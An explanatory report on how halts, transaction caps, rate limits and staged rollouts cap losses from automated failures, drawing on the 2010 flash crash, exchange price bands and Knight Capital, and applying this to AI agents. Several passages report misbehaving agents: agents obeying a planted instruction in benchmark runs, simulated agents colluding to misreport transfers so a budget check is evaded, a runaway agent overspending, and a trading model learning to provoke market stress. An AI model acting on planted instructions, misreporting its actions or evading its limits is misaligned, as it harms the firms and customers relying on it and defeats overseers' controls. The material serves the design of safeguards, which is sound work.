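# Engineered limits on automated failure, and which AI harms they can cap

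## How automated failures grow and what a bound does

Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall steeply. Banks refuse card payments above a set amount, websites turn away users who send too many requests, and software companies release a new version to a small share of users first. These practices all limit how much damage one automated failure can do. Researchers now propose similar limits for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. Whether such limits would work for AI agents depends on how an automated failure grows and what a limit does to it.

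### Why automated failures can be open-ended

When a program processes a payment instruction incorrectly, it repeats the wrong payment at machine speed, often from several copies at once, until somebody notices. A clerk who makes the same mistake sends one wrong payment and may catch the error before the next.

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule on automated access to exchanges, includes an example of how fast a trading error can grow. Trading algorithms could by then place more than 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctioned and kept repeating an order for 300 shares at $20, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in the two minutes staff took to detect it. The firm's loss would depend on the prices at which it could undo the trades. Without a limit, the value of the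 orders would keep growing until the fault was detected, reaching $1.44 billion after four minutes. In 2012 the broker Knight Capital let millions of erroneous orders through, which the SEC (2013) attributed to inadequate safeguards.

AI agents already show the pattern on a small scale. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a method for coordinating AI agents that write software, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 of computing before anyone detected it. By extrapolation, ten or more agents failing in parallel could cost over $100 an hour.

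Agents that read the same material also tend to fail together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) examined public test records in which many AI agents, working on different tasks, read the same planted instruction. On average, 84 per cent of the agents that encountered a given instruction took the same external action. The records come from benchmark runs rather than deployed agents, but they give little reason to expect agents to fail one at a time.

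A single failure of this sort can harm everything exposed to it, whether that is the whole account, every customer or every machine the program can reach, because it has no built-in limit.

### What counts as a bound

A bound is a limit built into a system so that one failure cannot do more than a stated amount of harm. That amount is the cap, measured in money, actions, machines or people affected. Every bound needs an enforcement point, a place in the system where software checks the limit and can block the action. A hard limit blocks the action, while a soft limit only produces a warning that the user can click through. *SPOQ* recommends budgets for agents with a warning at 80 per cent, a slowdown at 90 and a halt at 100, but only the halt bounds the spending.

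Prevention makes failures rarer but does not make them smaller. A bank might have an AI agent grant refunds when it is confident and refer doubtful cases to a person. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that an agent can be confident and wrong, for instance when it takes an ambiguous request as permission for something the customer did not intend. The error then passes the confidence check. The paper recommends a hard ceiling on what the agent may do alone.

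Some budgets that look like bounds are closer to prevention. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) derives the largest number of steps an agent may take before the probability of an unwanted event passes a chosen tolerance. The formula assumes that the risk at each step is constant and does not depend on the size of the budget, and the paper describes the result as "not a guarantee". To cap the harm, an operator must enforce the step limit and also know the most harm that one step can do.

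After a loss, insurance moves it to another party and refunds return some of it, but neither stops the next wrong payment, and an insurer without a policy limit takes over the open-ended exposure. A record of small losses also does not show that a bound exists. The runaway agent in the *SPOQ* case cost $15, but it would have cost more if it had been detected later.

### The loss inequality

A few quantities fix the size of a failure:

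**L ≤ n · h · (b + r · T) + R**

- L is the loss from one failure.
- n is the number of channels (agents, accounts or servers) that act at once.
- h is the most harm that one action can do.
- b is the burst, the number of actions a channel may take all at once.
- r is the number of further actions a channel may take per minute.
- T is the time in minutes from the first bad action to the stop.
- R is residual harm, which continues after the system that caused it has stopped.

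The bracketed term comes from the token bucket, a common design for rate limits. Each channel's bucket holds up to b tokens and refills at r tokens a minute. Each action uses one token, and the system refuses actions when the bucket is empty. In T minutes a channel can therefore take at most b + r · T actions, using the b tokens it started with and the r · T that arrive. Network engineers use the same rule for data traffic, and the letters here follow *Sub-additive service curves in the Network Calculus analysis* (2026). *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking* (Jiang, 2026) reviews the theorem that when separate flows each obey such a limit, their combined flow obeys a limit whose burst (b) and rate (r) are the sums of the individual ones. The limit for n identical channels is therefore n times the bracketed term, and multiplying by h converts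 it from actions to harm.

Many real limits take the form "no more than N actions in any period". Jiang shows that such a rule implies a burst of N and a rate of N divided by the length of the period. A limit of sixty payments in any hour allows nearly all sixty in the first second, even though the long-run average cannot exceed one a minute.

A hypothetical company runs four AI agents to pay its suppliers (n = 4). No payment may exceed $500 (h = 500). Each agent may send ten payments at once (b = 10) and two a minute after that (r = 2). Staff need 30 minutes to notice a fault and shut the agents down (T = 30). A wrong payment does no further damage after it is sent, so R = 0. If one faulty instruction reaches all four agents, each can send 10 + 2 × 30 = 70 wrong payments before the shutdown, losing up to $35,000 per agent and $140,000 in total.

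Now the company adds a daily cap of $20,000 on each agent. Each agent's $35,000 falls to $20,000, and the total falls to $80,000. If the company instead sets one $20,000 cap for all four agents together, an aggregate cap, it can lose at most $20,000 in a day, however many agents it adds. With an aggregate cap C that covers the whole failure, the inequality becomes L ≤ min(C, n · h · (b + r · T)) + R.

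Without enforced limits, the inequality still holds, but r is whatever the machine is capable of, T is however long people take, and n is however many copies are running, so nobody can calculate the right-hand side in advance.

The four families of device act on different terms. A halt automatically stops or pauses activity after a trigger, which is a measured event such as a price fall of a given size. A transaction cap limits one payment or the total. A rate limit restricts the number of actions in a period. A staged rollout releases a change to a small share of users or machines first and widens only if nothing goes wrong. The table changes one setting of the payment example at a time, keeping the others fixed, and only the third row has a daily cap.

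| Device | Term it limits | Change in the example | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | T | Agents stop after 5 minutes, not 30 | $40,000 |
| Transaction cap on each payment | h | No payment above $100 | $28,000 |
| Transaction cap on the total | The whole product | $20,000 a day for all four agents | $20,000 |
| Rate limit | b and r | A burst of 2, then 1 a minute | $64,000 |
| Staged rollout | n | One agent runs the new version first | $35,000 |

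A halt does not reduce the burst. Even if T were zero, four agents could send ten payments each, a total of $20,000. A staged rollout helps only with faults that the new version introduces and that appear before the company widens the release. If a bad instruction from outside reaches all four agents, n is four again.

### Six conditions for a bound to hold

Each term in the inequality depends on an assumption. If that assumption is false, the stated cap provides no protection. Six conditions follow.

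1. Passage: every route to the harm crosses the enforcement point. A single unchecked account adds a channel to which none of the limits apply.
2. Measure: the capped quantity really limits the harm, so that h is a maximum and not a typical value.
3. Speed: the stop comes in time. T has to include detection, the decision and the shutdown itself.
4. Stopping: the harm ends when the action ends. Otherwise R is the term that matters, and no limit on actions reduces it once the first bad action has happened.
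5. Independence: the bounded system cannot raise, rewrite or switch off its own bound.
6. Aggregation: the limit applies to the sum over accounts, copies and time, because separate allowances add up.

The six conditions apply to a harm pathway, the chain of steps from an AI system's action to the damage, rather than to a device. A payment cap can meet all six when the harm is stolen money. But if the agent making the payments emails out the customer list, a single email is enough to cause harm, and the harm continues for as long as other people copy the list.

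A group of automated agents can exceed a firm's overall limit even when each agent passes its own checks, which makes the problem easy to miss. Mohammadi simulated fifty AI purchasing agents, each with a rate limit and a $50,000 cap per order, at a firm willing to carry $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. A market signal prompted all of them to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, but the fleet exceeded the firm's limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. Ten agents stayed within the limit, while two hundred reached 9.7 times the limit and a thousand reached 48 times. When the simulation instead kept one running balance for the whole fleet and refused any order that would exceed the limit, the fleet stayed within it in every run. The exact multiples depend on settings chosen for the simulation, but total exposure grows with the number of agents because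 their orders add up, so any operator who only limits agents individually is open to this failure.

Losses also need to be added up across cap periods. Suppose the fault in the payment example runs from 11.45 pm to 12.15 am. Each agent can send $20,000 before midnight and another $15,000 after the daily cap resets, so the four separate caps prevent none of the $140,000 loss. The shared cap limits it to $40,000. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a purer case, in software where a failed step can send work back to an earlier step for repair. If each step has its own repair allowance, two steps can go on repairing each other forever without either allowance running out. The paper's proof that the process always finishes therefore needs one repair budget for the whole run.

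Mohammadi also tried a halt that stopped the fleet once the observed loss reached the firm's limit. The loss ended at 1.03 times the limit when it was observed instantly, but at 2.2 times when observation lagged by fifty time steps. That was hardly better than the 2.4 times without a halt, which makes sense because the buying surge lasted only fifty steps. Queues between the check and the harm cause a related problem. If a queue can hold actions back by up to Δ minutes, the burst at the far end grows from b to b + r · Δ, a standard result that Jiang also reviews. For example, if the company's bank holds approved payments for up to five minutes, each agent's burst there becomes 20, and up to $160,000 in payments can leave within half an hour. An enforcement point therefore works best close to the harm.

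Counting actions is a poor measure of potential loss when the actions differ. As Mohammadi points out, a draft order that the firm can still cancel, a completed order and a signed long-term contract each count as one action, but the losses that remain after any recovery differ widely. The simulated balance therefore charged each order a cautious estimate of its unrecoverable loss, so the protection depended on the quality of those estimates. The fleet exceeded the limit in 77 per cent of runs when colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, and in 59 per cent when a shared shock cut the recoverable share from 75 to 25 per cent. In the shock runs, the balance gave no sign that the limit had been exceeded.

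Computer security engineers have long required every request to pass through an independent check. They use the term "reference monitor" for a checker that examines every request, resists tampering and is small enough to analyse. The SEC separately adopted similar requirements for brokers in 2010. It had found that some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges without routing them through the brokers' systems, and that some trusted customers to have controls. Its rule required checks before the trade and, with limited exceptions, put them under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

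For AI agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues require a gate that the working agent cannot write to. They argue that a check in the same code as the work is only a convention that people have to keep. When they applied their methods to their own paper, they found six times that a bound was stated in a readable place but nothing enforced it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* extends independence to people, saying that someone other than the team that develops the agent should set and review its ceiling.

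### Three meanings of "circuit breaker"

An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when too much of it flows. Three quite different things have borrowed the name.

A circuit breaker on an exchange halts trading, usually when prices fall by a set amount. US markets have had market-wide breakers since October 1988, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, though the flash crash of 2010 did not trigger them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes similar breakers for economies in which AI agents trade with one another. These might trip when transactions between agents suddenly rise, or when one group of agents takes over a resource. The response would range from higher transaction costs and rate limits for particular agents to a pause of all non-essential activity. A full restart would have to wait until someone had classified the anomaly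 and, if necessary, contained it.

Programmers use the term "circuit breaker" for a pattern that protects one piece of software from the failure of another. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with making the pattern popular. A wrapper around each call to a remote service counts failures. While the breaker is "closed", calls go through. After a set number of failures, five in the article's example, it "opens", and further calls return an error without reaching the service. After a waiting period the breaker is "half-open" and allows a trial call. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes again, and if it fails, the wait restarts. This reduces the load on a struggling server and saves the programs calling it from long waits, but it does not limit the harm from calls that work. In the article's basic version, a successful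 call sets the failure count back to zero, so an agent that keeps successfully sending the wrong payment never trips the breaker.

"Circuit breaker" is also the name of a training method for language models, unrelated to the breakers used in trading and remote calls. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrain a model so that the internal activity that leads to harmful text turns in an unrelated direction and the harmful answer breaks off. In their tests on one version of Llama 3, the model complied with 3.8 per cent of harmful requests on average, down from 38.1 per cent. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, argues that the method's robustness may be overstated. Even at its best, the method is preventive, making harmful answers rarer without capping the harm that one can lead to.

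## Halting a market when prices move too fast

US exchanges built most of their present trading halts in response to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The US had had market-wide halts since 1988, but the crash did not trigger them. A five-second pause did halt trading in one futures contract, and its price began to recover at that moment. In the minutes around the pause, some shares that had been worth $40 sold for a penny.

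### How the flash crash unfolded

Worries about Greek government debt had already weakened the market that day. By 2 pm the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, had lost about 1.5 per cent, according to SEC chairman Schapiro's Senate testimony, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010).

At 2:32 pm a mutual fund group started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, later reconstructed the sale, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues,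 quotes their account.

That rule resembled a rate limit, but it had no fixed ceiling because the rate depended on how much everyone else traded. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If nervous traders then passed contracts back and forth and raised volume to 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even though nobody had become more willing to hold the contracts.

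The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45 pm. At first, high-frequency traders, other intermediaries and some longer-term buyers bought many of them. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, or funds that held those shares. This spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

Intermediaries buy in order to sell again soon, so they can absorb only a limited amount. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and identified the accounts that traded this way. Together, those accounts never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. As prices collapsed, the slower market makers among them changed their trading pattern, but the fastest, the high-frequency traders, did not. By 2:45:28 pm the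 remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number available at the start of the day.

At that second an automatic safeguard at CME, the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades, stopped trading in the contract. CME designed the safeguard to prevent chains of stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a certain level, so one such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If the waiting stop-loss orders would move the price beyond a set range, the exchange's computer pauses trading before it carries them out. The range for the E-mini is six index points, which was about 0.6 per cent of the contract's price at the time. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade takes place. An auction then sets a single reopening price.

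The pause lasted five seconds. According to CME Group, the contract hit its low of 1,056.00 at 2:45:28 pm. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to climb. The fund, which was the original seller, kept selling until about 2:51 pm while prices rose, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

The pause covered futures only, and shares kept falling. The Dow reached its low at 2:47 pm, 9.16 per cent below the previous day's close, and then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. Many individual shares moved much further. Procter & Gamble fell about 36 per cent and 3M about 18. Schapiro described one share that opened and closed above $40 but traded at a penny in between.

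Shares could trade at a penny because of "stub quotes". Some market makers had to offer both to buy and to sell at all times. When they did not want to trade, they quoted absurd prices that they never expected anyone to accept, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Once the real buyers had gone, the stub quotes were the best prices left, so orders to sell at whatever the market would pay were filled at those prices. Many of these were small investors' stop-loss orders. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) reports over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40 pm. Some buyers paid $100,000 a share because the stub quotes on the selling side were just as absurd.

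About 86 per cent of securities never fell as much as 10 per cent below their 2:40 pm price. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade like shares, made up about 70 per cent of the securities that fell by 60 per cent or more.

After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3 pm at a price at least 60 per cent away from the last price before 2:40. They cancelled trades in 326 securities. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while one who sold it for $17 did not. Cancelling trades helped the people with the worst losses, but it could not work as a cap because nobody knew the threshold beforehand.

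### Why the existing halts did not stop it

In 2010 market-wide halts depended on the Dow, and the first threshold was a fall of 10 per cent from the previous close. The Dow's fall stopped at 9.16 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading at that hour, because the first threshold did not then apply after 2:30 pm and the next was 20 per cent.

The choice of index mattered too. In slides for a joint meeting, SEC and CFTC staff (2010) put the S&P 500's fall in the same minutes at 8.58 per cent and that of an ETF tracking it at 10.12 per cent. Of the three figures for roughly the same event, only the ETF's is above 10 per cent. But no index-based halt would have protected the share that sold for a penny, because an average of many prices can fall by 9 per cent while one of them loses almost everything.

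The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) did have a mechanism for single shares, which it called liquidity replenishment points. When a share's price moved far enough, the exchange switched the share from automatic trading to a slower manual auction, so that a specialist could look for more buyers. Schapiro compared this to a speed bump, but the dozen or so other venues that traded the same shares had no such mechanism. Some observers argued that the slowdown made the fall worse, because sell orders went to those venues for immediate execution and met fewer buyers there.

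Others held that the slow-down worked as intended, attracting buyers in New York who absorbed part of the selling. CFTC and SEC staff set out both views in their preliminary report without choosing between them, and Schapiro told the Senate that the question needed more study. Judging by the staff's numbers, diversion was probably not the main cause of the most extreme prices. ETFs made up about 70 per cent of the worst cases, and almost all of those ETFs had their main listing on a different exchange, NYSE Arca. The New York slow-down could have diverted orders in some NYSE shares, but it can hardly explain the ETF prices.

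A separate rule may have had more to do with those. Exchanges normally have to pass an order on when another exchange shows a better price. Under an exception called "self-help", they may stop if that exchange repeatedly fails to respond within a second. Shortly before 2:40 pm, two exchanges declared self-help against NYSE Arca and stopped sending it orders, so their customers lost access to the buyers there. NYSE Arca denied having a system problem that justified this. Here again, each exchange acted alone, and the orders ended up in a thinner market.

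On either account, a halt on one venue works only if orders cannot go to another. After 2010, US regulators moved to rules that bind every venue, and the NYSE gave up its own slow-down mechanism. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* reported that the exchange objected and still believed the slow-downs had been of real benefit.

### From pauses to price bands

Under the first new rule, every US market paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The SEC approved these pauses for the S&P 500 on 10 June 2010 and extended them to the Russell 1000 and some ETFs on 10 September, according to the passage of the final report reproduced in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). Gordon (2010) reported in *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* that shares in about 30 S&P 500 companies had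 fallen that fast on 6 May.

A pause of this kind starts only after the price has moved. If a sell order meets a stub quote at one cent, that trade happens first and then triggers the pause, so the pause protects the next seller but not the one who sold at one cent.

In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement, which the SEC described as a market-wide "limit up-limit down" mechanism. It refuses the bad trade itself. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how it works:

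1. A central data processor calculates a reference price for each share, the average of its trades over the previous five minutes. It replaces an old reference price only if the new one would differ by at least 1 per cent.
2. It sets a price band around the reference price. For shares above $3 the band is 5 per cent each way for large companies and the more heavily traded ETFs, and 10 per cent for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and for large companies the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.
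3. Trades outside the band may not take place.
4. If the lowest price that any seller asks falls to the lower edge of the band, or the highest price that any buyer offers rises to the upper edge, the share enters a "limit state".
5. If nobody takes or withdraws that quote within 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses everywhere for five minutes.

For example, a large company's share with a reference price of $25 has a band from $23.75 to $26.25. If heavy selling brings the lowest asking price down to $23.75, the 15 seconds start. If a buyer buys at that price or the seller withdraws within that time, trading continues. If neither happens, the pause begins.

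The band limits how bad the price of a single trade can be. An investor who mistakenly sells 1,000 of these shares during a panic receives at least $23,750, which is $1,250 less than the reference value. On 6 May 2010, the same order could have executed against a one-cent stub quote and brought in $10.

The band does not cap how far the share can fall over a day, because the reference price follows the market down. Suppose the share drops to $23.80, just above the edge, and trades there for five minutes. The reference price then becomes $23.80, and the lower edge of the band falls to $22.61. A share that slid almost to the edge every five minutes would go from $25 to about $14 within an hour without triggering a pause.

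The bands deliberately allow large price falls, because a company's actual value can collapse in an hour and the exchanges want prices to be able to reflect that. They prevent sudden gaps, in which the price falls through an empty order book before anyone can respond.

Regulators also changed the market-wide halts. Since 2013 the halts have been based on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow, with lower thresholds. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent from the previous day's close stops all trading in US shares for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 pm. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the rest of the day, whatever the time. On 6 May 2010 both the Dow and the S&P 500 fell by well over 7 per cent, so the present rules would have stopped trading before 2:47 pm.

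| Device | What it compares | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME futures pause in 2010 | The price that waiting stop-loss orders would reach | More than 6 index points away | No trades for 5 seconds, then an auction |
| Single-share pause of June 2010 | The share's price with that of the last five minutes | 10% | No trades for 5 minutes |
| Limit Up-Limit Down, large companies above $3 | The best quotes with the average of the last five minutes | 5% | Trades beyond the band refused, and after 15 seconds a 5-minute pause |
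| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 with its previous close | 7% and 13% | No trades for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, last step | The S&P 500 with its previous close | 20% | Market closed for the day |

Trading pauses in single shares are now routine. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 10,763 in 2025, an average of about 43 per trading day, up from 8,787 in 2024. Smaller companies with a share price of $3 or more accounted for roughly 65 per cent of the pauses but only 41 per cent of the securities.

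Limit states were far more common, with 97,195 in 2025, and only about 11 per cent ended in a pause. In the rest, somebody took or withdrew the quote within 15 seconds. So refusing worse prices for a few seconds was usually enough, without stopping the market.

The counts do not show how many pauses helped, because a pause that saved investors from a bad price counts the same as one that interrupted a justified fall. The committee concluded that the 2025 results did not suggest any need to recalibrate the bands. But its members, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator, run the scheme, and they did not compare the results with what would have happened without it.

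The bands also apply only from 9:30 am to 4 pm, while some trading systems already operate overnight and exchanges plan to do the same. The committee was still drafting bands for overnight trading when it submitted its report in May 2026. The SEC approved them on 5 August 2026, and they should take effect on 6 December, along with overnight trading on exchanges.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes an overnight price band that, unlike the daytime one, uses two reference prices. These are the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 pm (National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) gives the time as 7:30). The lower limit is 20 per cent below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20 per cent above the higher one. If a share closes at $25 and its last such trade is at $24, it can trade between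 $19.20 and $30 from 9 pm to 4 am. For low-priced shares, a minimum width of $3 makes the band wider than 20 per cent, so a $10 share can fall to $7.

These edges stay fixed all night, so unlike the daytime bands, they cap the total fall during the session, at least in theory. Reaching an edge does not automatically pause trading, but the share's main listing exchange may halt it, and any halt lasts for the rest of the session. Many companies publish their results early in the morning, and the exchanges did not want the previous day's price to limit a justified move, so they proposed ending the bands at 4 am. An investor whose sale the system refused at 3:59 am may therefore get a much lower price a minute later.

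### What halts achieve, and what they make worse

The best-known evidence for halts is the five-second pause of 6 May. Prices began to recover at exactly that point, while the large seller was still selling, which suggests that the pause gave buyers time to return. The same safeguard had stopped the E-mini several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008. But 6 May was a single event with nothing to compare it with, and buyers might have returned at 1,056 without a pause because the price was so low.

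*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) covers many more cases. It uses Nasdaq order records to study the single-share pauses introduced after the crash. It compares how trading changed around a pause with how it changed where there was none, so that general turbulence at the time is not counted as an effect of the pause.

The study found that pauses tended to break short-lived price trends and improved price discovery, so prices better reflected the available information. But volatility rose after the pauses, and so did the gap between buying and selling prices, which is a cost to everyone who trades. The study concluded that regulators face a trade-off between protecting investors from extreme prices and keeping trading cheap and orderly.

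Hautsch and Horvath also found that traders changed their behavior in anticipation of a pause. This is the main theoretical objection to halts. If investors expect trading to halt at a certain price, those who may need to sell have a reason to do so before the price gets there, and their selling pushes the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how a circuit breaker could push a falling price toward its trigger even if all investors are perfectly rational. The model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic about shares than the other. The optimists normally borrow money to own more shares. This is reasonable while they can sell at any moment, but dangerous if the market may close and leave them stuck with the loan and the shares. They therefore cut their holdings as the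 price nears the trigger. The pessimists have to buy those shares, and they only do so at a lower price.

The price when the market halts then reflects the pessimists' opinion, even if they own little of the market. In the model, a halt rule lowers share prices, raises volatility and makes the price more likely to reach the trigger. The effect may be smaller in real markets, because the model assumes that the market stays closed for the rest of the trading period after a halt, which gives investors more reason to get out than a 15-minute break would.

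China came close to testing this in January 2016. It had just introduced market-wide halts based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A fall of 5 per cent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of the rule, the index triggered both halts. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of the opening, and the loss reached 7 per cent within a minute or two of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

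The speed of the second fall is consistent with the magnet effect. Prices had only two percentage points further to fall before the market closed for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had to do it at once. But investors also had real reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and Chinese shares kept falling that month after the halts were removed. I read the episode as strong evidence against putting two steps so close together, but weaker evidence against halts in general.

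The US steps, at 7 and 13 per cent, are further apart. They were tested in March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic. The S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The fall did not reach 13 per cent on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the halts and concluded in 2021 that they had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. However, the group's own members helped to run the rules it was judging, and four halts in ten days are too few to separate the effect of the pauses from everything else that was happening.

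The halts did not prevent losses. The index closed down 7.6 per cent on 9 March, 9.5 per cent on 12 March and about 12 per cent on 16 March. Investors had learned that much of the economy was about to shut, and they still had reason to sell after a 15-minute halt.

A halt therefore caps only the losses from trading at a bad price. Nobody can trade while it lasts, and a price band also limits how bad the price can be before the halt begins. If a $25 share is still worth $25 and there are just no buyers, this can save a seller nearly $25 a share. But if the company has lost two-fifths of its value, a holder of 1,000 shares is $10,000 poorer however many times trading pauses.

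A halt also does not limit what one faulty program can lose while prices stay calm. For example, a program might repeatedly buy shares and sell them for a cent less. At 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares, it would complete 500 round trips and lose $1,500 every second, or $90,000 a minute. If the market is deep enough, the price hardly moves, so the trades trigger no price band or halt. Limiting this loss requires a check on the firm's own orders, which is the purpose of the SEC's market access rule.

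### Whether halts will work on AI traders

Automated programs already did much of the trading in 2010, and a five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in prices. A newer worry is that systems that learn their own strategies could learn which price moves trigger a pause and what happens near those thresholds.

In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether to add new responses to sudden volatility, or change existing ones such as circuit breakers, in case AI-driven trading sets off flash crashes.

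In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described how a trading model might learn that it makes more money in times of market stress and then act to make stress more likely, without anyone having intended it. Such a model would have no reason to avoid triggering a halt, and if it profits from the rush of selling just before one, it may help start that rush. Setting the halt at a different percentage fall would only change the price at which this happens.

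Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *How the financial authorities can respond to AI threats to financial stability*, doubted that authorities could rely on switching off AI systems in a crisis the way they suspend trading in a flash crash. Once the market depends on these systems, nobody may know how it would function without them. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the loss of buyers did more damage than the speed of the seller, so switching off the programs that supply buy orders could cause the shortage of buyers that a halt is meant to relieve.

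These arguments are predictions that no market-wide crash has yet tested. Existing evidence supports part of the concern, because Hautsch and Horvath found that traders were adjusting to pauses in advance years before the current generation of AI. It also gives some reason to prefer price bands to halts where machines do the trading. A program that anticipates a halt can gain by selling first, but it cannot cause trades outside a price band, however well it predicts the band's edge. The overnight rules add a halt that depends on an exchange official's judgement, which would be harder for a program to predict than a fixed percentage. Such a halt is slower, because somebody has to notice the problem in the middle of the night and decide to act.

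## Capping the size and total of transactions

A program that keeps trading at a small loss in a calm market does not trigger a trading halt, so the firm that runs it has to check its own orders against a cap. Banks and card companies do the same with payments, and since 2025 several of them have been designing caps for purchases by AI agents. The designer of a cap has to decide what it counts and whether to check before or after the transaction.

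### What to count and when to check

A cap can apply to each transaction, to the running total, or to the position, which is what a firm holds at a given moment.

Suppose an AI agent buys office supplies and may spend up to $100 on each purchase. By mistake, it orders a $90 chair every minute. Each order is under the limit, so after eight hours the company has bought 480 chairs for $43,200. The cap limits the cost of each order but not the number of orders. If the company also limits total spending to $1,000 a day, the agent can buy 11 chairs for $990, and the system refuses the twelfth.

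A cap on the running total suits an agent that only spends, but it works less well for a trading firm, which can have an enormous turnover in a day while never holding much. Trading firms therefore often cap the position, which is the amount held at any one time. If a program can hold at most $10,000 worth of shares, it loses at most $2,000 when their price falls 20 per cent. But a position cap does not stop a program that keeps buying shares and selling them at a small loss, because its holdings stay under the cap. Stopping this requires a second limit, on the day's losses or on turnover.

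A position cap also has to allow orders that reduce the position. Otherwise a firm that reaches its limit cannot sell what it holds and is stuck with the large position the cap was meant to prevent.

A system that checks each transaction before it goes through can refuse any that would exceed the cap. A check made afterwards can only stop the next transaction, so the overshoot is the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. A program that spends $1,000 a second can exceed its cap by $60,000 if the monitor adds up the total once a minute.

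When several copies of a program share a cap, the system has to set money aside in the same step in which it approves a request. Suppose fifty agents share a budget of $1,000 and have spent $900. If each requests another $100 at the same moment, and the system checks the total for every request before it records any purchase, it approves all of them and the total reaches $5,900. Card issuers reduce a customer's available credit as soon as they approve a purchase, even though the shop is paid later. A trading firm similarly has to count orders still waiting in the market as if they had already gone through.

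### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in one of its programs ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight had set a limit on the account where the damage built up, but had not connected the limit to the program sending the orders. Knight settled without admitting or denying these findings, which appear in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

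The program, called SMARS, was a router that took each customer order, known as a parent order, and sent one or more smaller child orders to exchanges. Its servers still held code for an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had its own cap, a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

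In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

Before the market opened at 9:30 am on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, its staff generally did not review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

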